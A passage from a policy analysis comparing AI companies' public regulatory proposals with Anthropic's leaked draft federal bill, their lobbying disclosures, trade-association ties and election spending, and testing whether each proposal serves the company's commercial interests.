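Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had called the FRONTIER Act the best AI safety bill ever introduced, expected auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Banning fees that depend on the result would not prevent this, because an evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. The framework partly guarded against this with a rule that a developer could lose its next release if its evaluator was unqualified; without that rule,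 a developer has little to lose by hiring a bad evaluator.

Anthropic can fairly answer that its framework only suggested most of these remedies. The framework mentioned "exploring" licenses and said that agencies "could" rate evaluators, because there is no mature evaluation industry yet. If licenses were required from the first day, developers might have nobody to hire. A bill could avoid this by starting with simple registration and letting the Commerce Department add standards later, but Hashim reports that the draft never lets the department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, argued that a bill displacing many state safety laws should at least create federal rules "that can evolve in time".

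The FRONTIER Act is stricter about the independence of auditors, as well as about licensing. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the bill would require auditors to tell the Commerce Department who owns them, and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, to report every year on whether auditors were still independent of the AI industry. The post also says that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident don't have to involve harm. One is any loss of control over a model, whereas Anthropic's framework would require a report on loss of control only if it injured or killed someone.

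Weak evaluators would also make the blocking power harder to use. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the evaluator would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. The Commerce Department would have to build its own case for the court, but most of its evidence would come from an evaluator the developer had chosen and paid.

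### State laws and lawsuits

In June, Anthropic said it would accept preemption of state laws only under a federal law at least as strong as its framework. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* quotes the company as wanting preemption to be "surgical". Anthropic's draft bill would preempt the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws but spare laws on matters such as child safety and civil rights. The FRONTIER Act does much the same. But the company's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which Hashim says the FRONTIER Act would not do.

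The draft preempts subjects close to those the framework had listed as possible candidates. The bigger problem is that the framework supported preemption only if the federal law was strong enough. The draft is weaker than the framework on the grounds for a block, evaluators and rulemaking, so by Anthropic's own test it was not strong enough to displace any state law.

Calvin went further and argued that the bill "likely makes it harder than under existing law" to obtain a court order restricting a frontier model. That could be right for state courts, but it is less certain overall because the draft would also create a federal power to block models for catastrophic risk, a power no current statute expressly provides.

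The framework and the draft bill appear to agree on the main point about liability. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft preserves "the role of state common law on liability", so injured people could still bring ordinary negligence suits. His description does not cover lawsuits under state statutes, which the framework also protected, or the framework's rule that complying with federal law is no defense. Damages also come after the harm, so no one could use a negligence suit to get around the ban on suspensions and have a state court halt a dangerous model before a catastrophe.

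### Anthropic's reply

Cimino answered the critics within days, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz. He wrote that federal policymakers had asked what the framework would look like as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared a draft with a small number of offices. The draft did not include everything the company wanted to become law, he said, and some of Amodei's ideas about slowing development were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could be written into legislation.

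Mowshowitz replied that everyone understands a circulated bill to be a request and not a perfect solution. He was troubled that Anthropic had still been offering this one in September, which suggested that it would accept a compromise he considered unacceptable. The draft is better evidence of what Anthropic would accept than of what it most wanted.

Cimino made his largest concessions on preemption. He said Anthropic would revise the wording to make clear that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. States could then set the standards that the draft does not let the Commerce Department set. He also said that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not constrain regulation at the state or federal level, so the preemption clause may have been partly a bargaining offer.

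He defended the court procedure by arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, though he agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Anthropic has reason to worry about abuse after the government's June order against its Fable 5 model and the company's dispute with the Pentagon. An official who could suspend a company's main product without a judge's approval could also threaten to do so for unrelated reasons.

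Mowshowitz takes that danger seriously, and he called the Fable 5 episode a terrible way to use such a power. But he argues that some AI accidents would be irreversible, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterward. Cimino had compared the draft to the law on urgent workplace dangers, and Mowshowitz answered that in those cases a court can issue a temporary order without notifying the other side. Anthropic's framework had already proposed a compromise, temporary bans that lapse unless a court upholds them. These would let officials act in an emergency while limiting how long a bad decision could hurt a company.

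Cimino also said that the draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If so, it would protect Anthropic less than its critics suppose, because officials could repeat the Fable 5 order under the same export-control powers. The government would also still have an emergency option, though one it designed for other purposes.

### Motives, and the drafts nobody has seen

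Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the bill to protect itself after a capricious administration targeted it. He quotes Mowshowitz's similar view that Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than it fears a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone. The court clauses fit this view well, but other clauses have simpler explanations. Cimino said the damage threshold came straight from California law, and the overbroad preemption could be careless drafting or a concession to the offices that asked for the text. The bill alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the offices' requests and Anthropic's earlier drafts would help by showing who wanted each clause and what it replaced.

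The leak also lets people compare Anthropic's public and private positions, a comparison its competitors have not faced. OpenAI, Google and Meta may have given Congress weaker drafts, stronger ones or none, so the leak does not show that Anthropic is unusually two-faced or that its private position is weaker than theirs. Even the leaked draft would let a court block a dangerous model, a power that OpenAI's public blueprint would not give CAISI.

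### Amodei's account in December

The argument revived in early December, when Bullock wrote that Anthropic's leaders had always been good at saying sensible things about safety legislation but that it was time to judge the company by its actions. Amodei answered in a long post on 7 December. According to *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, he described the text as an attempt to put the framework into legislative language and not even a first draft of a bill. He took responsibility for staff packaging the language so that it looked like a complete bill and for a preemption clause that was too broad.

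Amodei also said that he had never read the draft, because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. For a real bill, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks talking to members of Congress. He contrasted it with SB 1047, for which he had personally written several alternative structures and most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments. The draft is therefore weaker evidence of his own views, but it is still good evidence of the company's position, since Anthropic's staff gave it to Congress and the company's spokesperson called the contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

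He cited Anthropic's work in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts for laws stronger than SB 53. He also said the company had played a key part in passing the Illinois law, which he considered the strongest in the country. The leaked draft would have preempted that law.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that Amodei said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed. He also said he would personally join the lobbying over state and federal AI bills in the coming months. Neither account of his post mentions the revised preemption clause that Cimino promised seven weeks earlier.

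## Lobbying disclosures, trade associations and election spending

Anthropic's draft bill became public because someone leaked it. The lobbying reports required by federal law would not have revealed it. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company that employs its own lobbyists must report every quarter how much it spent, which subjects it lobbied on and which parts of government it contacted. These reports show fairly well how much effort a company puts into lobbying the federal government, but they include almost nothing about what it asked for.

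### One filing, line by line

In a filing posted on 20 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1,560,000 on lobbying from January to March. It used "Method A", which follows the Lobbying Disclosure Act's definition of lobbying and covers contacts with federal officials and the work that supports those contacts. Companies may instead use definitions from the tax code, which can include state lobbying and appeals to the public, so two companies' totals aren't always comparable.

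The filing uses three general issue codes: CPI for the computer industry, SCI for science and technology, and DEF for defense. Anthropic lists specific subjects under each code, and most of the text is the same under all three. It cites three bills by number: the KIDS Act on children's online safety, the AI OVERWATCH Act on export controls, and the Economy of the Future Commission Act. It also lists the annual defense bill. Other entries are as broad as "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards".

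Anthropic reported contacting the House, the Senate and the White House under every code. Filers do not have to say which members or committees a lobbyist met, or when. They must list new lobbyists' earlier government jobs, and the form shows that one of Anthropic's seven lobbyists was a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025.

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter is more informative. It has seven issue codes, lists 12 bills by number and adds the Commerce and Treasury Departments to the offices contacted. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 discloses much less. It reports spending of $890,000 and contacts with Congress, the White House and the Commerce and Labor Departments, but names no bill. One entry reads, in full, "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". The Act asks for bill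 numbers where practicable, but a company that lobbied only on general subjects would have none to give.

### What the filings leave out

Lobbyists on opposite sides of a bill can file identical disclosure entries. Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia both reported lobbying on export controls in early 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Nvidia has been trying to reverse the ban on selling its best chips to China, according to *Who Is Lobbying on AI Regulation, and What They Actually Want* (2026), from the trade site Everything-PR. Anthropic later left a trade association that was fighting new chip-export bills.

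The filings also omit the wording a company asked for. Meta regularly lists children's online safety among the subjects it lobbies on. The advocacy group Issue One alleges in *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* that Meta tried to add language to the Kids Online Safety Act that would have given the industry immunity from claims over child safety and privacy. Meta's filings can't confirm or refute this, because they would show the bill's name whether Meta had asked for immunity or for stricter rules.

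Companies also do not have to divide their lobbying spending by subject. Meta's large total covers encryption, privacy and cross-border data as well as AI, so outsiders cannot tell how much went to AI.

Some people who influence policy don't appear in lobbying disclosures. An employee who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying generally doesn't count as a lobbyist, so a chief executive such as Altman can meet congressional leaders without being listed. Consultants who advise a company without contacting officials don't have to register either. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives the example of the defense company TurbineOne, which pays a large lobbying firm for help with its AI messaging. The firm isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so the fees aren't public.

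State lobbying is the largest gap in federal disclosures on frontier AI, because only states have passed frontier safety laws. Everything-PR reports that CalMatters found Meta spent at least $4.6 million lobbying California officials in 2025, its most since it began in 2010. A federal report under Method A would not include any of that spending.

State lobbying registers vary in how much they reveal. California requires quarterly reports that list bills and payments, but readers usually have to look elsewhere for a company's position on a bill, such as in the committee analysis of SB 53. Colorado requires lobbyists to disclose whether they support, oppose or are only monitoring a bill. A similar federal rule would settle many arguments about what AI companies want from Congress.

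Companies in the EU Transparency Register report their lobbying costs as a yearly range instead of a quarterly amount. They also list the EU policies they try to influence and the associations they belong to. The European Commission separately publishes its commissioners' and senior officials' meetings with lobbyists, including the date and subject, so a reader could learn that a company had met a particular commissioner about the AI Act. A US filing would not show this. But the register doesn't require a company to publish what it asked for. Time magazine, for example, needed freedom-of-information requests to get OpenAI's 2022 paper on the AI Act.

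### Spending by company

Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about a ninth as much, but their spending is growing much faster.

| Company | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | $7.1 million | $5.99 million | $5.9 million |
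| Google | $13.10 million | $2.9 million | $3.57 million | No figure found |
| Microsoft | $9.36 million | About $2.3 million | $2.69 million | No figure found |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.6 million | $1.97 million | $2.1 million |
| OpenAI | Just under $3 million | $1 million | $1.2 million | $1.5 million |

OpenAI's 2025 figure comes from Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*, and Microsoft's comes from Everything-PR. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives Anthropic's 2025 total and most of the second-quarter amounts, while Quartz (2026) gives Anthropic's exact second-quarter amount. Gold (2026) reported Meta's third-quarter spending in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, and Everything-PR compiled the other two companies' third-quarter figures. Microsoft's first-quarter figure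 is an estimate, calculated by subtracting the second-quarter amount from the roughly $5 million for the half-year in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times.

Anthropic spent about $5.6 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, 80% more than in all of 2025. Meta spent about $19 million, slightly less than in the same months of 2025. Its 2025 spending started unusually high, at $8 million in the first quarter, when the company was fighting the government's antitrust case in court, according to Axios' *Meta outspends other tech giants in Q1 2025 lobbying* (2025). Anthropic was also in a dispute with the government in 2026, over military use of its models, so its increase doesn't necessarily reflect interest in safety legislation.

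Adding outside lobbying firms' reports to the table would count some money twice. These firms file separately for each client, as Fierce Government Relations' *Lobbying Registration* for Anthropic and a similar form from Hogan Lovells for OpenAI illustrate. Under federal rules, a company's own report should already include what it pays such firms. Everything-PR incorrectly describes the company figures as excluding those payments.

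Double counting may explain why published totals disagree. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the government watchdog POGO, puts third-quarter spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million. The companies' individual totals add up to $5.8 million, and counting outside firms' fees twice could account for the difference. Bloomberg Government avoids the problem by counting only what lobbying firms earned from AI-related work, almost $130 million in 2025. That figure measures the lobbying business, but adding it to the companies' own totals would count some fees twice.

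A company's lobbying total can also be too low if it leaves out one of the company's legal entities. OpenAI has filed under two entities and Google under three, and Bloomberg Government combines each company's filings.

### Comparing the filings with the proposals

Military use is the clearest example of a subject that Anthropic lobbied on but left out of its June framework, which sets no limits on it. Anthropic's first-quarter filing lists military procurement, supply chain risk and the Pentagon's "acceptable use policy", the subjects of its dispute with the department. Its filing for the second quarter, when the framework was published, adds two bills on military AI, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act and the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act. Anthropic had a plausible reason to leave military use out, because the framework dealt with all large developers and the dispute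 concerned its own contracts.

Anthropic's lobbying on children's safety is a less obvious mismatch with its policy proposals. Its policy summary leaves the subject to the states, but the company lobbied on two federal bills about it, the KIDS Act and the GUARD Act. The filings are compatible with Anthropic wanting Congress either to protect state authority or to pass national rules.

OpenAI lobbied on copyright in every quarter for which its lobbying subjects are known, from late 2025 to mid-2026. Its June blueprint covers frontier safety but has no rule on disclosing training data, the main point where copyright and AI regulation overlap. OpenAI had argued publicly in March 2025 that training on copyrighted work should remain legal, but someone who read only the blueprint would not know that the company was lobbying on copyright.

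Google's filings and proposals match better. Axios reports that Google lobbied on children's safety, copyright, chips and training workers for AI in early 2026, and Google's June paper covers at least three of these. Meta lobbied on AI transparency in the second quarter, but its August manifesto doesn't mention audits. Microsoft, whose last full plan dates from 2023, lobbied on taxes, software patents, digital trade and AI in education, among other things. Those subjects reflect its software business more than they show whether it still wants licenses for powerful models.

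On antitrust, private lobbying seems to have followed the public proposals and then gone further. In June, OpenAI and Anthropic asked for legal protection to share safety information. In September, Amodei called for agreements between AI companies to slow development together. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow such agreements, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Judging by the headline, the administration objected that an exemption would protect the leading companies from competitors.

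A proposal's absence from a company's lobbying filings is weak evidence that the company didn't lobby for it, because a broad entry could cover it. OpenAI's filings don't mention audits, incident reports, whistleblowers or CAISI, the main elements of its blueprint, but the entry "artificial intelligence" could cover all of them. Anthropic's entry "Legislation, Regulations and Standards" would likewise cover the draft bill it gave to congressional offices, which was probably its most important lobbying of the year on frontier safety.

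Amodei's tax proposal is a better example of one that Anthropic may not have pursued. He suggested taxing AI companies or raising the capital gains tax to support people who lose their jobs. Anthropic's second-quarter filing doesn't list taxes as a lobbying issue, and it lists the company's Treasury contacts under computing, science and defense. It does include three bills on AI and the workforce, which could help the government measure job losses but, judging from their titles, would not provide anyone with an income. Amodei's essay came out in June, so Anthropic had only about three weeks of the quarter in which to lobby for the proposal. If the next few filings still don't list taxes, it would be fair to say that the company hasn't pursued it.

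### Trade associations

Companies can also lobby through trade associations, which collect dues from their members and speak for an industry. When an association opposes a bill, its staff usually consult members, draft a letter and sign it in the association's name. Legislators learn that the industry objects, but may not learn which members asked for the letter, went along with it or disagreed.

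Trade associations allow a company to oppose a bill and later welcome the resulting law without contradicting anything it has signed. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Meta, fought New York's RAISE Act. TechNet, whose members include Google, opposed California's SB 53 unless legislators amended it. The associations could have taken the credit if either bill had failed, and when both passed, the companies had no opposition letters of their own to explain.

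Trade associations also have many lobbyists. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) reports that the US Chamber of Commerce had 91 working on AI in 2025, compared with 63 for Microsoft and 55 for Meta. The figures come from Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026), which searched disclosures for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "data centers". This method would miss lobbyists who described the same work as "energy infrastructure", and would count someone who mentioned AI once the same as someone who worked on it all year.

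Members do not necessarily share their association's position. They compete with each other, and an association may follow its largest contributors or settle on wording that most members can tolerate. Anthropic, for example, resigned from an association in September over the group's opposition to the chip-export bills. Until then, anyone inferring positions from membership lists would have counted Anthropic as an opponent of the bills.

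Attributing a trade association's position to a member company requires further evidence, such as the company's own testimony, a leaked email or a public document that makes the same argument. Google's paper overlaps with TechNet's objections to SB 53, so Google probably agreed with TechNet on disclosure, but the overlap doesn't show that Google asked TechNet to oppose the bill.

### Election spending

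Companies can't give directly to candidates for Congress, but they can set up a political action committee (PAC) that collects limited donations from employees, as Anthropic did in April with AnthroPAC. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that each employee may give up to $5,000 a year and that the PAC will support both parties. The larger sums go to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, and to nonprofits that don't have to name their donors.

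| Group | Main funders | Stated aim | Latest totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and its affiliates | Venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman; other investors | One national AI framework instead of differing state laws | More than $140 million raised by April 2026; just over $20 million left after the election |
| Meta's state committees | Meta | Elect state candidates who favor AI development | About $65 million planned |
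| Public First Action | Anthropic, with $40 million | Keep state authority over AI, protect whistleblowers and require disclosure before release | About $28 million spent by late October |

Most of these totals come from Everything-PR's compilation of news reports. Meta's total is a budget that reporters were already citing in February, so it may differ from what the committees spent. Anthropic's first $20 million came in February, and Earle (2026) reported in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that a second $20 million followed in late July.

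Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups by late September. This total is a fair measure of the industry's interest in the election, but it combines money from donors who wanted opposite results.

Leading the Future is linked to OpenAI mainly through the company's president, Brockman, who gave $12.5 million, and through OpenAI's investors. The group aims to override state law, as OpenAI's blueprint does, but the blueprint also proposes audits and safety tests, and Brockman's personal donation is not company policy. Anthropic's donations came from the company itself, so they are better evidence of its views.

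Anthropic's donations to Public First Action also seem partly at odds with its lobbying. The group wants to preserve state authority over AI. Anthropic sent it the second $20 million in July, and in September the company was still offering Congress a draft bill that would have overridden the strongest state safety laws. Anthropic could answer that it accepts preemption only in exchange for strong federal rules, and that a donor doesn't have to agree with every aim of a group it funds. Still, the donations and the draft bill together suggest that the company cared more about getting safety rules than about which level of government wrote them.

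The fight over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, was the most expensive. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future and the Public First network spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores. Leading the Future's side attacked him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Leading the Future may have hoped mainly to warn other legislators, though Bot Mutiny also notes that Bores thought the money had drawn more attention to AI.

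Voters who saw the groups' advertisements could easily have missed what the money was for. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), published by the investigative outlet Bellingcat, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Think Big, one of Leading the Future's affiliates, praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", while another AI-funded advertisement called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Moore found early in the year that Leading the Future's affiliates mostly didn't mention AI. The advertisements are therefore poor evidence of the policies the donors want, and the groups' choice of candidates and own statements are a better guide.

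Leading the Future became more cautious after the primaries. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races by late October. He also reported that Leading the Future had moved more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to his request for comment.

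Its largest general election bet was on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. Two of its affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, who lost to Democrat Annie Andrews by 51.1% to 46.7%. Most of the other Republicans that AI super PACs backed also lost, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but it had campaigned for the other side, and Republicans did badly across the country. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, notes that super PACs can also improve their record by supporting candidates who are sure to win. She found that most of the money crypto and AI groups spent on competitive races went to candidates who lost.

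## Whether the proposals follow what each company sells

Lobbying reports and donations show how hard a company tries to influence policy, but rarely show why it wants a particular rule. Critics often suspect that companies want rules that help sell their products. Economists have several theories of how that would work, and each predicts different proposals.

### Why a company might ask for regulation

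*The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 paper by the economist George Stigler, argued that industries usually acquire the regulation they live under and that it operates mainly for their benefit. An industry may want four things from government: money, control over who can enter the market, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. Money is often of limited use, because new firms will enter the market to claim a share of it. Besides help against substitutes, an industry may want help for products that sell alongside its own, as when butter producers want the government to suppress margarine and encourage bread.

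Stigler looked at the details of a rule to find who benefited from it. In the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railroads, Texas and Louisiana let trucks that served only one railroad station carry 14,000 pounds, but limited those that served two or more, and so competed with the trains, to 7,000 pounds. Concern about damage to the roads would not explain that difference.

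Economists now call this regulatory capture, although Stigler never used the phrase in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. According to a critique in ProMarket, he overclaimed by describing capture as the rule. In the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version, summarized on the blog Conversable Economist (2022), even regulation that does good on balance can favor large firms, as when the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller banks to leave the market.

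A company can also profit from a rule that raises its own costs, as long as the rule hurts its competitors more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, noted that a mandatory product standard might exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, worked out when this is profitable: the market price has to rise by more than the company's own average cost does. They added that a rule can both enrich a company and fix a real problem. If a rule could not plausibly raise competitors' costs, that motive can be ruled out, but the rule is not necessarily good for the public.

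*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains how a regulation can win support from groups with different motives. Baptists had moral reasons to back laws that closed bars on Sundays, and bootleggers backed them because the bars were their competition. On this theory, a company's proposal will share an aim with advocates who have no money at stake, but its details will favor the company.

Companies can also restrain themselves so that the public doesn't bother to fight for a stricter law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, studied 17 toxic chemicals whose release was not regulated. American emissions of them fell by 40% from 1987 to 1992, and emissions were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. The public can gain from this, because it gets some of what it wants without having to fight for a law. But their model assumes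 that a company cannot take back its voluntary measures, and an AI company can usually rewrite a safety pledge.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments on environmental policy in which modest voluntary programs made voters, activists and officials less likely to seek strict rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026 comes fairly close to that level of participation.

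The simplest explanation is that a company believes what it says. The table sets out what each explanation would lead a reader to expect.

| Explanation | How the company gains | What its proposal should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory capture | Government pays the industry or limits competition | Subsidies, licenses, curbs on substitutes |
| Raising rivals' costs | Competitors pay more to comply than it does | Duties that it already meets and they don't |
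| Bootleggers and Baptists | Advocates with no financial stake make its case | A popular aim, with details that favor the company |
| Heading off stricter law | The public stops pressing for more | Mild or voluntary measures when a stricter law looks likely |
| Sincere belief | It may not gain | Costly duties on itself, which it still supports when its business changes |

### A $20 million compliance bill

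Suppose a new law costs every AI developer $20 million a year in staff, tests and audits. For a firm with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 4% of revenue, which could turn a profit into a loss. For a firm with $20 billion, it is 0.1%. The larger firm could willingly support the law and let the cost drive smaller competitors out of the market.

When the heads of Google and OpenAI were calling for regulation, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that compliance involves large fixed costs and so weighs more on small firms and newcomers, whatever the larger companies intend.

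A fixed cost helps the large firm only if it makes competitors close or keeps them from starting. It doesn't make serving another customer more expensive, so it doesn't push prices up directly. According to Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals fixed costs*, most of the early research on raising rivals' costs dealt with costs that grow with output. Those results therefore don't automatically apply to a fixed cost such as an audit bill.

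Revenue thresholds change the prediction more. Under Anthropic's framework, a firm that earned $499 million from AI and spent less than $1 billion on AI research and development would pay nothing, which would give start-ups an advantage over Anthropic. The disadvantage would fall on firms just over the line, which would pay the full 4% of their revenue. Research spending would also bring in some firms with little revenue. A firm that earned $100 million and spent $1.2 billion on research would pay 20% of its revenue, but less than 2% of its research budget, which its investors could probably bear.

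OpenAI's blueprint gives no figure, but it calls for avoiding unnecessary barriers to start-ups and for not "locking today's industry structure into law". Google's paper has no revenue test. Any company that had developed a frontier model would have to join the new regulator, which the industry would fund. The lack of a revenue test hardly matters with a threshold of 10^26 operations, because few small firms can afford to train such a model. It could matter under the capability test that Google wants later, since a small firm with a cheap model that was very good at hacking would have the same duties as Google. There is a good safety reason for this, because a developer's revenue doesn't change how dangerous its model is. Still, the theory of raising rivals' costs fits Google's paper better than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

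Proposing an exemption for small firms is not necessarily generous either, because a company gives up nothing by suggesting one if it expects legislators to grant it anyway. California and New York had already set thresholds of $500 million. Stigler observed that small firms tend to get more from politics than their size would suggest. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8%.

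### Requests that would help the company

In the summary of its paper, Google asks Congress to require "watermarks like SynthID", its own tool for marking AI-generated media. Google would have little to build, while a competitor without a watermark would have to develop or adopt one. This is close to Salop and Scheffman's mandatory product standard. But in the detailed section, Google asks only for "commonly supported technical standards" and also recommends C2PA, a cross-industry specification for recording where a file came from. Under that wording, a competitor could comply without using SynthID.

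**Copyright.** Google wants training on public web pages to remain fair use, the American legal doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. OpenAI has asked for much the same. The request would help AI developers in general against publishers and artists, so industry capture explains it better than an attack on rivals. Google would handle infringing output through notices and takedowns, a system it already runs on YouTube. In March 2025 it also asked the government to open government datasets for commercial AI training, as Meyer reported.

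Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic wants developers to monitor for unauthorized distillation of their models and to have channels for reporting it to the government and each other. It sells access to models whose weights it keeps private, so it could lose customers to a cheap copy. It also has a safety argument: a model that is safe to release is no longer safe if someone can quietly copy it.

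Zuckerberg, by contrast, defended distillation, saying "you can learn from anything you can observe", according to Fortune (2026). An earlier Fortune article (2026) noted that Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A company that is behind has more to gain from copying the leaders than to lose from being copied. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that OpenAI, another leader, has lobbied for help against large-scale distillation.

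Self-interest explains the companies' requests well here, because it would give leaders and followers reason to ask for opposite things, and they did. The fit isn't perfect, though. Meta's newest distilled model at the time, Muse Glimmer, came from its own larger model, Muse Spark, and a rule against unauthorized copying would not prevent that.

**Open models.** In 2026, Meta first declined to release Muse Spark's weights, citing safety, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer's weights and promised to open a version of Muse Spark within weeks. Nobody can take back weights that people have downloaded, so a government that wants a say over an open model has to act before its release. Meta therefore has more to lose from pre-release reviews than a company that can switch its model off.

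Meta resisted review even when its best model was closed. In June, it was the only major American developer that had not agreed to submit its models for federal review (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*). Meta said it hoped to sign an agreement soon (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). In August, Zuckerberg opposed a planned 30-day voluntary review, saying it was rather long, according to 凤凰网's *6500字“檄文”杀入AI圈，万亿科技巨头要改游戏规则* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times. Meta seems to have opposed review more consistently than it has supported open weights.

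Meta also has an ally who seems to support its position on principle rather than for profit. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, called Mark Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch on his best day" but agreed with him about the importance of open-source AI.

**Government customers.** OpenAI's proposed ban on unevaluated frontier systems in federal agencies would probably not hurt its own sales, because OpenAI already gives CAISI its models to test before release. When OpenAI published the idea in early June, Meta was the American company the ban would have hurt most, though Meta could have avoided it by agreeing to tests. Foreign developers might find that harder. In 2025 OpenAI had also suggested banning Chinese models that create privacy and security risks.

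**Chips.** In March 2025 Anthropic wanted to stop Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China and to tighten limits on chip imports by many other countries. Its June 2026 framework does not mention chip exports, but Anthropic has since left a trade association over the issue. Anthropic doesn't sell chips, and Chinese developers compete with it. OpenAI also wants stronger export controls. It calls America's lead in computing both an economic and national security priority and "a frontier safety strategy", giving a self-interested reason and a public-interest reason in the same sentence.

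**Cloud computing.** Microsoft's 2023 plan would have required licenses for the data centers that train powerful models. In 2025 it asked for more resources to enforce a rule that the most advanced chips could go only to foreign data centers certified by the US government. It warned that small providers in Asia and the Middle East were renting out chips without asking who the customers were. A large cloud company could expect to win some of those customers. Google also sells cloud computing, yet it complained that the same export rules placed "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers. Their products alone cannot explain why Microsoft wanted stricter enforcement and Google wanted relief.

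### Requests that would cost the company

Anthropic's proposal to let the government block dangerous models would apply to its own. If a company earned $20 billion a year, half of it from one model, and the government blocked that model for 90 days, the company would lose about $2.5 billion, more than 100 times the $20 million compliance bill. It would also lose some customers to competitors.

Sincere belief explains Anthropic's support for this power better than an expectation that the government would use it mostly against less careful competitors. The government could also act against Anthropic, as it did in June when it ordered the company to cut off access to its Fable 5 model. In November Amodei still called for powers that would reach training and internal use. Sincere belief explains the leaked draft bill less well, because the draft made a block much harder to obtain than the public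 framework did.

Anthropic also wants fines to rise with a company's worldwide revenue, which would expose it to larger fines as it grows, and it rejects a safe harbor for companies that comply. Both positions are the opposite of what a developer would request if it only wanted protection from lawsuits.

**Children.** Google wants a federal ban on unpredictable rewards and game-like features that encourage children to use AI chatbots in unhealthy ways. Besides its rules on emotional dependence and self-harm, Google would require chatbots to filter out romantic content and repeatedly remind children that they are not talking to a person.

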